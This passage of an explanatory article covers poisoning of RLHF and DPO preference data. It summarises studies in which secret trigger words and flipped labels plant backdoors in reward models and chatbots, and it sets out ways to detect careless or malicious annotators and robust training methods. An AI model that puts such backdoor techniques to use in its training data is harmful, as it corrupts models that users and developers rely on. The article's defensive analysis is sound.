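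The chatbot was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the data, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. At 3%, the attack worked if the researchers ran the reinforcement learning step twice, or if the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" and suggest that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggest RLHF is robust because it already has to work despite frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

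That reassurance applied to one training method. Pathmanathan and colleagues reported in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment? Maybe more so than you think* (2024) that altering 0.5% of the data could plant a backdoor in models trained with DPO, compared with at least 4% for conventional RLHF. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

### What a single flip does

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes mathematically how flipped labels can affect DPO. "Offline" means that training uses a fixed dataset that people finished labeling beforehand.

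Their central result follows from the formula for preference labels. Under that formula, reversing a label changes its push on the model by the same amount, however sure the model is. Suppose the model gives response A an 88% chance of beating B. A label for A pushes the model towards A with a strength of 0.12, the gap between 88% and certainty, while a label for B pushes it towards B with a strength of 0.88. Changing the label from A to B therefore shifts the push by 0.12 + 0.88 = 1. If the model had started at 50%, each push would have been 0.5 and the shift would still have been 1.

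Yang and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that represents each response as a fixed list of numerical features and learns only how much weight to give each one. Each flipped label then shifts the training signal by a fixed amount and in a fixed direction, which depends on how the two responses differ. An attacker who wants a particular model needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to the right total. In a full language model, the features change during training, so the shifts do too.

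The arrows help explain why random errors do so little. Each arrow points opposite to the original label's effect on the model, so randomly selected flips point, on average, against the dataset's overall effect. They weaken what the model learns from the dataset without pushing it toward something else. Flips that are chosen deliberately can combine to push the model in a different direction.

They also give a minimum number of flips for any attack on this simplified model. Let *G* be the strength with which the honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's target, and let β be DPO's constant for how far the model may move from its reference copy. No flip can shift the training signal by more than 2β, so reaching the target exactly takes at least

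*G* / 2β

flips. If β is 0.1 and *G* is 20, that is 100 flips. The true number may be much higher, and some targets are out of reach because no combination of the available pairs points the right way.

Honest labels therefore protect the model. *G* adds up the pull of every comparison, so doubling the amount of similar data roughly doubles the minimum number of labels an attacker must flip. This means the share of labels an attacker controls matters more than the number. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues (2025), in which attackers who add new comparisons instead of flipping old ones need a number that grows in proportion to the dataset.

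The paper's experiments are a modest test of its theory. Using small samples from Stanford Human Preferences, the researchers reversed a known set of labels, worked out which model those flips would produce, and checked whether their algorithms could find the flips. In one test, the algorithms found all seven flips among 50 comparisons, and the resulting model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. But those flips made up 14% of the labels, and the researchers knew beforehand that the target was reachable, so the tests are weak evidence of how many flipped labels would corrupt a commercial chatbot.

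### Why RLHF looks both robust and fragile

The table sets the main results side by side. All of them concern models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

| Experiment | What the researchers trained | Share altered | Did the attacker control prompts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, random | Reward model | 30% | No attacker | Kept 79–95% of its best accuracy |
| Shi and colleagues, random | Reward model | 5% | No attacker | Safety fell by 1 point or less, chat by about 5 |
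| Shi and colleagues, chosen | Reward model | 0.5% | No | Safety fell by 8–9 points |
| Wang and colleagues, chosen | Chatbot, by RLHF | 5% | No | Answers grew by about a third |
| Rando and Tramèr, backdoor | Reward model | 0.5% | Yes | Usually favoured harmful replies after the secret word |
| Rando and Tramèr, backdoor | Chatbot, by RLHF | About 5% | Yes | Backdoor appeared |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, backdoor | Chatbot, by DPO | 0.5% | Yes | Backdoor appeared |

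Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what researchers measured. Rando and Tramèr's reward model scored as well as ever on ordinary prompts but very badly on prompts with the secret word. Researchers could have called the same model robust or fragile, depending on which score they reported. An error that affects one prompt in a thousand is hard to detect in an average score.

The training method also matters. DPO trains the language model directly on the altered comparisons. In RLHF, the model trains on its own responses, which the attacker can't choose or label. It has to produce harmful responses before the corrupted reward model can reward them, and it does so less often when only a few training prompts contain the secret word. This probably explains much of the gap between 0.5% and 5%.

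An attacker who controls the prompts has another advantage. A saboteur's labels normally compete with honest labels on similar prompts, but adding a secret word creates a new group of prompts that nobody else has labelled. Even if the false labels make up only 0.5% of the dataset, they are all the labels in that group. Consistent with this, Rando and Tramèr found that using the most harmful conversations instead of a random selection made little difference to the reward model.

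An attacker without that control can use a word that already appears in other people's prompts. Wang and colleagues tried this with questions containing "How". The altered chatbot gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of other prompts, where about 50% would be expected from an unaffected chatbot. The backdoor made longer answers more likely but did not guarantee them. The attack also required flipping labels across a large dataset, which would be hard for a rater who sees only their own tasks.

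A rater who only picks A or B is therefore in a much weaker position than the attackers in the backdoor studies. An annotator who also writes the prompts, or a chatbot user whose feedback is used in training, is closer to the attackers' position.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and the poisoned documents made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Roughly the same number of documents worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

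The experiment doesn't show that 250 bad labels could do the same to a chatbot. The poisoners wrote entire documents, including the trigger and the gibberish that followed it, and the model learned to imitate the text. An ordinary annotator only chooses between two responses. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, but they again supplied complete examples.

The number 250 happens to be close to the 212 comparisons that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, but corrupting their chatbot took about 2,100, and the attacker still had to write the prompts. None of the studies above tested whether the number of preference labels an attacker needs stays constant as the dataset grows. The mathematical results for DPO suggest that it doesn't if the attacker can only flip labels.

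The result is still a warning to developers who let annotators or users write text. It also makes small percentages less reassuring, because 0.01% of a very large dataset can be thousands of examples.

### Simulated annotators

In all these studies, the researchers altered existing labels with software rather than studying people who labelled carelessly or maliciously. This let them control the error rate exactly but left out much of what real annotators do.

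Random flips are a fair model of random clicking on randomly assigned tasks, but tired annotators make more mistakes on close calls, and annotators who skim for keywords repeat the same mistake. Of the experiments described here, Chittepu and colleagues' second test comes closest to modeling human error, but it involved an unusual kind of label.

The simulated saboteurs had unrealistic advantages. Most could search an entire dataset for the best labels to reverse, and some could use a reward model trained on clean data, whereas the contractors in Cox's account get one task at a time. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages of training. They note that their attacker worked with conversations from an existing dataset, and that the results might differ if the annotator judged responses from the model under attack.

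We therefore can't tell from the experiments how much damage Cox's contractor did. The contractor had little choice over which pairs to judge, so the closest match is probably a small share of random flips. At 2.5% or less, those flips made almost no measurable difference to Shi and colleagues' reward models.

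## What label records can show about intent

In the flipping experiments, the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had flipped them. A developer who notices something odd about an annotator has only the labels, the time each one took, the account it came from and perhaps a written comment. These records can show that the errors follow a pattern that chance would hardly ever produce, but they rarely show what the annotator wanted, because careless, confused and malicious people can all leave the same pattern. Investigators therefore usually start with the labels, which are the easiest evidence to get, and end with the annotator's own words.

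### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer that the developer mixes in with ordinary tasks to measure an annotator's accuracy. The simplest kind only tests whether the annotator is paying attention. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a school science essay. One response is an essay, and the others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The team removed annotators who failed two or more of these tests during training.

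Passing such a test shows that someone read the responses, but not that they would take the same care with a harder choice. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that gold questions for preference labels should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. A "wrong" answer is no evidence against an annotator when careful people split evenly on the question, and annotators may treat a question differently from the rest of their work if it looks like a test.

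They suggest using an existing reward model to find candidate pairs for the answer key. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs it was most certain about. Experts can then discard unsuitable pairs, which matters because a mistake in the answer key would count against careful annotators.

The researchers tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research participants. They compared realistic gold questions with ones that simply told annotators which option to pick. For each type, they split the annotators into those who got every gold question right and those who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on ordinary tasks between the two groups was larger when the gold questions were realistic.

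### What a score of 15 out of 50 means

Suppose a rater gets 15 of 50 two-choice gold questions right. A careful rater might get 45, and someone who clicks at random gets 25 on average. A random clicker would score 15 or lower only about once in 300 attempts. That doesn't make the odds 299 to 1 that this rater is a saboteur, because the odds also depend on how likely a saboteur would be to get such a score and how common saboteurs are.

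Take a saboteur who picks the worse answer half the time and guesses otherwise. This person is right only when a guess happens to be lucky, which is a quarter of the time. A pure guesser is right half the time. The score is likelier from the saboteur by a factor of

(1/4)^15 × (3/4)^35 / (1/2)^50 ≈ 44

If guessers outnumber such saboteurs 19 to 1, the odds of sabotage are 44 to 19, or a probability of about 70%. If guessers outnumber them 99 to 1, it's about 31%. The number of questions also matters. A rater who got 3 out of 10 has the same percentage right, but a saboteur is only about twice as likely as a guesser to get that score, so at 19 to 1 the probability of sabotage would be about 10%. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

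All these probabilities assume that guessing and part-time sabotage are the only explanations. An honest rater who is normally right 90% of the time would also score about 15 if they had the comparison scale backwards for three-quarters of the job before noticing.

A score of 5 out of 50 is even more ambiguous. A rater who is normally 90% accurate but had the scale backwards throughout would get 5 right on average, and so would an equally skilled saboteur who tried to pick the worse answer every time. More questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because both would keep scoring about 10%. A few questions with plain "A" and "B" buttons might, since the honest rater's score should rise to about 90%.

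### Agreement with other annotators

Gold questions cost money and produce no new data, so developers also compare annotators with one another. In the earlier majority-vote example, three raters each err independently 10% of the time. If someone else replaces the third rater, the other two will both be right on 81% of messages, both be wrong on 1%, and disagree on the remaining 18%, where the new rater's vote decides the label.

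| Third rater | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Careful, right 90% of the time | 2.8% |
| Clicks at random | 10% |
| Always wrong | 19% |
| Always wrong, but the developer reverses the labels | 1% |

The random clicker gets half of the splits wrong and the saboteur gets all of them wrong. But once the developer knows about the saboteur and reverses their labels, every split comes out right, and the only errors left are the 1% where both careful raters were wrong. A known saboteur is then more useful than a third careful rater. To be wrong every time, a person has to know the right answer, so their labels contain that answer in reverse. The random clicker's labels contain no such information. (Real saboteurs make mistakes too. One who hits the wrong answer only 90% of the time would, after reversal, be as good as a careful rater.)

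Agreement rates also help identify these people. The two careful raters agree with each other 82% of the time, but each agrees with the random clicker 50% of the time and with the saboteur only 10%.

Real annotators also disagree because some items are hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 165 US crowdworkers disagreed more on ambiguous texts. Their disagreement, measured roughly as the chance that two workers label the same text differently, was 14 percentage points higher on the texts that AI models disagreed about most than on those the models agreed about most. An annotator who happens to receive ambiguous texts will therefore look less reliable than one who receives easy ones.

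Low agreement can also be hard to interpret when the annotator has passed the attention checks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a hate speech project in which one annotator passed them but agreed with the others little more than chance would produce (a score of 0.13) on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded this person, which probably made the labels more consistent, but the annotator may have sincerely understood "negative" differently.

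*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) shows how easily a low score can lead researchers to accuse workers of malice. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to label Reddit posts and comments as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Eight workers labelled each one. When agreement in two batches was lower than expected, the researchers found that several prolific workers had labelled without reading, either at random or by a fixed rule. They classed anyone who matched the majority less than 25% of the time as "malicious" and replaced those workers' labels. Agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the other.

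Removing these labels clearly helped, but the word "malicious" isn't justified. A score below 25% doesn't prove deliberate mislabelling, even though random choice among three answers would match the majority a third of the time. Only 4.5% of the final labels were "pro-Brexit", so a worker who clicked that answer every time to save effort would match the majority about 4.5% of the time, without any wish to damage the data. The paper describes the workers' strategy as doing as much as possible with as little effort as possible, which is careless labelling.

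The same kind of laziness can also produce high agreement. About 78% of the final labels were "neither", so a worker who always clicked "neither" would look fairly reliable. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected ratings of AI-generated images, looked separately for raters who chose "not harmful" very often, because they might pass the other checks.

### Agreement with oneself

Comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's can take a lot of the expert's time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that for three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 of an annotator's labels to judge reliably how attentive that person was. Most pairs in those datasets are close calls, on which careful people often disagree.

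One proposed test is to show the annotator some of the same pairs twice. Someone who clicks at random will repeat their answer half the time, while a careful annotator should nearly always repeat it. This avoids penalising people with unusual preferences. But it detects only carelessness, because a saboteur who always picks the worse response is also consistent, as is someone who has misread the scale.

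Ordinary people can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* searched two preference datasets for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of the pairs from one dataset and 36% from the other. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper argues that inattention can't fully explain these differences, because people who pass attention checks also contradict themselves.

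### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight, however inaccurate they are. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a way to estimate each annotator's error pattern and the true labels together. They had patient records in mind, where answers may conflict and nobody knows the true one.

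The method gives each annotator a table of probabilities, known as a confusion matrix. If the task is to sort messages into complaints and non-complaints, the table has one row for each true category. The first row might show that an annotator labels real complaints "complaint" 90% of the time and "not a complaint" 10% of the time. If the developer knew the true labels, it would be easy to fill in the tables, and if the developer knew the tables, it would be easy to estimate the true labels. Since both are unknown, the method alternates between them:

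1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and count how often each annotator gave each label to each kind of message. This fills in the tables. Also estimate what share of messages are complaints.
3. Use the tables and that share to recalculate the probability that each message is a complaint, so that reliable annotators count for more.
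4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a ready-made version, describes the same two alternating steps.

Suppose the method has found that the first two of three raters are right 90% of the time and the third only 10% of the time, and that half of all messages are complaints. The first rater labels a message a complaint, and the other two say it isn't. If it is a complaint, the probability of getting these three labels is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. If it isn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The message therefore has a 90% probability of being a complaint, although two of the three raters said it wasn't. The method has in effect reversed the third rater's label. If that rater had clicked at random, both products would have been 0.045, and the third label would have made no difference.

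An investigator can use the tables to tell a random clicker from a consistent saboteur. The random clicker's two rows look the same, while the saboteur's are the reverse of a careful annotator's. But someone who misread the scale has the same table as the saboteur.

The method can also get the raters' reliability exactly backwards. Two raters who are right 90% of the time and one who is always wrong produce the same pattern of agreement as two who are wrong 90% of the time and one who is always right. Starting from a majority vote normally leads the method to rate the larger group as accurate, so if most annotators are saboteurs or have the scale backwards, it will identify the honest minority as the problem. Including some items with known answers can prevent this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used the method to combine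 labels from two AI classifiers, initialized it with 400 human-labelled examples.

Shared mistakes cause a similar failure. The method assumes that annotators err independently given the true label, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls a simplified but very useful version of reality. If most annotators take the sarcastic "Great, another delay" for praise, the method will treat their answer as the truth and rate the one person who noticed the sarcasm as less reliable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions could also make raters' errors correlated, so that a hundred labels contain less information than a hundred independent ones would.

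Collusion exploits the assumption that raters make errors independently. If one person runs two accounts, each of which seems to be right 80% of the time, both accounts might choose response B while a separate rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A. A method that treats the two accounts as independent gives odds of 16 to 9 in favour of B. If it counted the person once, the odds would be 9 to 4 in favour of A.

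*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two more assumptions, that annotators behave the same way throughout and that their answers depend on an item only through its true label. The standard method will therefore miss someone who starts mislabelling halfway through or who targets one topic. Suppose 150 of 500 complaints are sarcastic, and an annotator mislabels only those. The table will show a 30% error rate on complaints, but not that every error involved sarcasm. The method also assumes that each item has one true label, so if careful people would split 55 to 45 on a preference label, it treats the smaller group as mistaken.

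### Time per task

A person who reads 250 words a minute needs more than two minutes to read two 300-word responses, so a rater who spends five seconds on each such pair can't be reading them. *SLVMEval* (2026), which paid crowdworkers to compare videos, looked for workers who finished implausibly quickly for the length of the videos, kept contradicting near-unanimous answers, or got 20% or less right on tasks where most workers managed about 80%. The researchers manually reviewed those who showed several of these signs and excluded 227 workers in all.

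Fast labelling is better evidence of carelessness than of sabotage. A saboteur who wants to pick the worse response has to work out which one it is, which takes about as long as honest labelling. Someone who clicks without reading will usually be right about half the time, unless they use a shortcut that tends to pick the worse response, such as always choosing the shorter one when longer responses tend to be better. Very low accuracy with normal reading times therefore makes carelessness less likely, though the labeller may still have misread the scale.

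A normal completion time doesn't prove that an annotator did the work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys in which some participants seemed to use AI to write their answers. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for the other participants, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A check for unusually quick work would have missed many of them.

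### Which topics and when

An annotator's overall accuracy, like a model's, can hide errors on a single topic. Someone who labels 200 messages, 30 of them sarcastic, and gets 20 wrong has 90% accuracy, which looks fine. If the errors were spread at random, about 3 would involve sarcastic messages. If 12 do, chance is a very poor explanation, because the probability of random errors including at least that many sarcastic messages is below 1 in 100,000.

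However, the annotator may just be bad at sarcasm. An investigator can look for other mistakes that each explanation predicts. Someone who skims for keywords should also mistake some praise for complaints, such as "No delays at all, for once". A saboteur who wants sarcastic complaints to go unnoticed has no reason to make that mistake. The investigator can also check whether other annotators struggle with the same messages. If the investigator checks a hundred topics for each of a thousand annotators, some annotators will look suspicious by chance, so a pattern found this way needs testing on new labels.

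The order of the errors can distinguish between explanations that predict the same number of errors. The honest rater who noticed the reversed scale three-quarters of the way through would get most of the early gold questions wrong and most of the later ones right. The part-time saboteur's 35 errors would normally be spread across the whole job. If many annotators' error rates change on the same day, the most likely cause is a new guideline or a change to the interface.

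Gradual change is common in honest work. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. The Setswana students' agreement also fell over time. An annotator whose errors begin the day after a pay dispute is a more obvious suspect, but they may just have stopped trying.

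### Links between accounts

Coordinated annotators may share internet addresses, payment details, working hours or mistakes. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, because careful people working separately also give the same correct answers. If two annotators each get 10 of 100 gold questions wrong independently, they should have about one error in common. If they have nine in common, they may be copying each other, or one person may be using both accounts. Shared errors on hard questions are weaker evidence, because careful people tend to get the same ones wrong.

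Xu and Malkin found that 41% of participants in one MTurk survey had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of those on Prolific. They suggest this may indicate coordination, but it could also have an innocent explanation, such as a shared network.

Links between accounts prove little about intent because they are common among ordinary workers. Beck notes that several people may share one crowdworking account, and that workers use online forums to exchange advice on how to earn money faster. Twenty accounts may therefore show the same odd habit because their users read the same tip. According to research Beck cites, one such forum community generally condemned cheating but tolerated loopholes and low effort on badly paid tasks.

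### How common careless and dishonest work is

The gold question calculation depended on the ratio of guessers to saboteurs. Recent studies provide a good deal of evidence about guessers, but the results depend heavily on how researchers recruit people and the tasks they assign.

The clearest comparison comes from Xu and Malkin, who ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, as part of a study of 250 people. They flagged participants who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer into every open question, or admitted to using AI. They could not independently check who had used AI.

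Other figures come from checks that researchers ran to clean their data. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) paid crowdworkers to evaluate summaries and offered a bonus for passing a simple attention check. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, had crowdworkers judge statements and ran quality checks at the end. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited from a pool that Prolific had already vetted for AI evaluation work.

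| Study | Participants | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | 50 | Signs of AI use | 8% flagged |
| Xu and Malkin, MTurk | 49 | Signs of AI use | 84% flagged |
| *Real-World Summarization* | Crowdworkers | One attention check | 76% failed |
| *In Crowd Veritas* | 677 who reached the end | Several quality checks | 55% failed at least one |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 424 from a vetted pool | Three attention checks | 1% excluded |
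| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 3,603 | Attention tests and audits | More than 350 removed |

The thesis began with 2,742 participants, but three-quarters dropped out, so the 55% applies to an unusual group. The vetted pool is probably a better guide to a well-run rating project than an open marketplace. Even so, inattention is clearly common enough that an investigator should consider it first.

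AI use and random clicking may also go together. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although every AI model the researchers tried answered it correctly. The researchers suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Nine of the 155 researchers who took Velutharambath and colleagues' survey about AI use among crowdworkers admitted to using AI to fill in part of it.

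Outright dishonesty is also well documented, mostly in older studies that Beck reviews. In two of them, people lied for money rather than to change a model. In the first, about twice as many people claimed to have an autistic child when a task required it as when it didn't. In the second, people knowingly gave wrong answers for better pay, and did so less when they sensed someone might catch them.

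None of these studies counted people who mislabelled data to damage a model. The ratio of 19 guessers to 1 saboteur is therefore only an illustration, and the real ratio could be far more lopsided. If it were 999 to 1, the probability of sabotage given a score of 15 out of 50 would be about 4%.

### Messages and interviews

Sometimes the annotator has explained the label, as in the critiques that contractors write on OpenAI's Project Lily. If an annotator praises response A for accuracy and criticises response B for inventing a source, but rates B higher, they clearly knew which response was better. This rules out random clicking, so the rating was a slip, a misreading of the scale or deliberate mislabelling.

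In *Whose View of Safety?*, reviewers looked for this sort of evidence before discarding anyone's work. They considered whether mistakes on the attention checks were reasonable, and they could keep a rater's data because of a thoughtful comment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* asked for written reasons for 28% of labels in the main phase and removed people whose reasons were repeatedly poor. It also removed people for "active adversarial behavior", which included pasted feedback and suspected AI use. As with the Brexit workers, pasting feedback or using AI fits a wish to save time at least as well as a wish to do harm.

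Messages from outside the labelling software can be much stronger evidence of intent. An offer of payment for particular wrong answers, or a group chat that plans them, shows a purpose that a table of errors cannot show. Cox's contractor is known to have attempted sabotage only because they told a reporter. On a gold test, their mixture of random clicks and worst answers might have produced a result like the score of 15.

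If there are no such messages, the investigator can question the annotator. It's best to start with neutral topics, such as what a 5 means on the comparison scale, and to go through a few tasks together before mentioning any suspicion. An annotator who had the scale backwards will often give good reasons for the opposite of the label they entered.

Denials are weak evidence. Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used AI and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Everyone on Prolific said no, including those whose copying and pasting suggested that they had. An annotator who might lose their job has much more reason to deny using AI. Admissions aren't always reliable either. On MTurk, 39% of participants said that they had used AI, but Xu and Malkin suspect that some of them clicked an answer at random.

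## What to do once the errors have been classified

Much of the repair work is the same whether an annotator was confused, careless or malicious, so a developer can start before knowing the annotator's intent. The cause matters more for preventing a repeat and judging how far the damage might extend.

| Response | Honest or careless error | Deliberate mislabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Yes | Yes |
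| Find the affected labels | Those with the same cause | Everything the person or linked accounts touched |
| Relabel | A random sample | A random sample, plus all labels on suspicious topics |
| Compare models with and without the labels | Yes | Yes, with extra tests for targeted behaviour |
| Prevent a repeat | Fix instructions, pay, time limits and training | Restrict access and involve the security team |
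| Use noise-tolerant training | Often helps | Not enough on its own |

### Repairs that don't depend on the cause

The developer should copy the records before anyone corrects them. The copy should include the labels, their timing, the version of the guidelines the annotator used, and the layout of the rating screen. If someone rewrites a confusing guideline first, nobody may be able to tell later what the annotator read.

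To find the affected labels, the developer starts with the cause of the error. A confusing guideline affects the labels of everyone who worked under it, while a misread scale may affect only one person's labels from one week. The developer also needs a list of the models already trained on those labels.

New annotators should relabel a random sample of the suspected annotator's work without seeing the original labels. If they find that 80 of 400 labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 16% and 24%. They should also relabel some of the other annotators' work, because a 20% error rate means little if everyone else's is 18%.

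To measure the damage, the developer trains the model twice from the same starting point, once with the affected labels and once without, and compares the test scores. Removing labels also shrinks the training set, so a third run should instead leave out the same number of randomly chosen labels. The developer needs to repeat each run because scores vary by chance. The answers to the test questions must be trustworthy and free of the same errors.

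### Fixing the conditions behind honest and careless errors

An annotator who misread the comparison scale needs a clearer one, and the developer may be able to correct the old labels by reversing them. Labels from random clicks can't be corrected this way, so the developer has to discard or replace them.

Some errors follow from how a company organises the work. If it allows one minute for a pair that takes two minutes to read, people have to skim. In the Communications Workers of America survey, two-thirds of US data workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said that they were paid when no tasks were available. Unpaid waiting gives people a reason to accept tasks they don't understand. Paying for waiting and training time would weaken that incentive.

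Collecting more than one label per message also helps, and it needn't triple the cost. The two careful raters in the earlier example agreed on 82% of messages, so the developer needs a third careful rater only for the other 18%. This takes an average of 2.18 labels per message instead of three, with the same 2.8% error rate. For mistakes that most annotators share, the developer needs better instructions or training instead.

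### R³M: a correction for each label

Some wrong labels will get through anyway, and certain training methods limit the harm they do. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced one called R³M. It adds a correction, δ, to the standard preference formula for each comparison. If *d* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the probability of the recorded label becomes

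1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + δ)))

When δ is zero, this is the ordinary formula. A large δ accounts for a label that is unlikely given the scores alone, so the scores need to change less to fit it.

Without some restriction, corrections could explain every label and the reward model would learn nothing. R³M therefore adds a penalty to the usual loss, equal to the size of δ multiplied by a constant λ between 0 and 1. For a given *d*, the best correction is

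δ = ln(1/λ − 1) − *d*

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose λ is 0.5, which makes the logarithm zero, and the reward model scores response A two points above B. A label for A needs no correction, so it pushes the model towards A with the usual strength of 0.12. A label for B has a *d* of −2, so its correction is 2, and its push in the wrong direction falls from 0.88 to 0.5. A smaller λ would weaken that push further, but it would also weaken many correct labels on close calls.

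Bukharin and colleagues assume that δ is zero for most comparisons, a property called sparsity. They prove that, under this assumption and some technical conditions, the reward model can be about as accurate as one trained on clean labels. The errors can be deliberate, but their number has to grow more slowly than the dataset. If 10,000 labels included 100 wrong ones, for instance, a million might include 1,000, so the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) object that the share of wrong labels in real preference data doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. A project that hires ten times as many people will probably hire about ten times as many who click at random.

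R³M helped modestly when the researchers used it with DPO to train Llama 2 7B on two datasets without adding errors to them. With Claude 3 as the judge, the resulting model's answers beat the starting model's 64% of the time in dialogue and 62% in summarisation, compared with 60% and 58% for ordinary DPO.

The test of R³M closest to sabotage used three simulated robots and flipped the labels on the clearest comparisons, where one option was much better than the other. With 6.25% of labels flipped, a robot called Ant achieved 92% of the score it could reach with a perfect reward when trained with R³M, compared with 88% under ordinary training. With 25% flipped, the figures were 26% and 21%, and the other two robots did worse. R³M usually reduced the damage from these errors but couldn't prevent a collapse in performance.

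R³M applied corrections to 1.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset. Pan and colleagues, using Cleanlab, flagged 39% of their samples from the same dataset. Because these estimates differ so much, a flag from a training method is poor evidence that a label is wrong, let alone that the annotator did anything improper.

### Later methods and chosen errors

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, can reverse a label as well as weaken it. It gives each comparison a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of *p*, RW-DPO replaces that with

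*wp* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)

A weight of 1 keeps the label as it is, 1/2 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the label strongly contradicts the model.

In a simulation that flipped only clear-cut comparisons, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. A simpler method with R³M's structure flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 35% of the correct ones, so about four in five of its flags were wrong. RW-DPO's flags were less reliable when Luo and colleagues trained a real language model on data with 10–30% of labels flipped at random, and at most half of the flags were right.

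Some uncertainty about whether a label was flipped is unavoidable when each comparison has only one label. Suppose 88% of careful people would prefer A, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Even someone who knew the 88% figure would be wrong about whether a label was flipped about 12% of the time.

A method can also improve a model without finding the wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as possibly clean, flipped or a tie, and adjusts training accordingly. When Luo and colleagues tested it, its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict. Yet its models did as well as RW-DPO's, and both did slightly better than ordinary DPO trained on data with no added errors.

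Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct. Luo and colleagues also simulated label flips tied to a feature unrelated to quality, much as a saboteur might mark down every formal answer. They measured the angle between the learned preferences and the true ones, where zero is perfect. The angle was 0.591 for ordinary DPO, 0.566 for RW-DPO, and 0.153 for training on the correct labels.

Pan and colleagues' method leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar examples. They acknowledge that it may work poorly if an adversary's errors mimic the patterns in clean data. For instance, if 100 of 150 sarcastic complaints have the wrong label, the 50 correct labels conflict with the majority.

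*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence against chosen errors in a simplified version of DPO. Before training, the defence scores each pair by how much a flip would change the training signal. This depends on how different the two responses are, not on which one the annotator picked. The defence then removes the *K* highest-scoring pairs, where *K* is the largest number of flips the developer expects.

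In tests with 48,000 of 160,000 labels flipped, the defence brought the model about 88% closer to one trained on clean labels when the flips were on the highest-scoring pairs. Against an attacker aiming for a particular model, removing pairs brought the trained model only 9% closer to the clean-label one than a standard penalty did alone. The mathematical guarantee fails if *K* is too low, but a high *K* discards good data.

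*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) gives a way to estimate the share of flipped labels, which might help a developer choose *K*. But the estimate relies on an assumption about what contaminated data looks like, and an adversary's labels may not satisfy it.

### Paying annotators to pay attention

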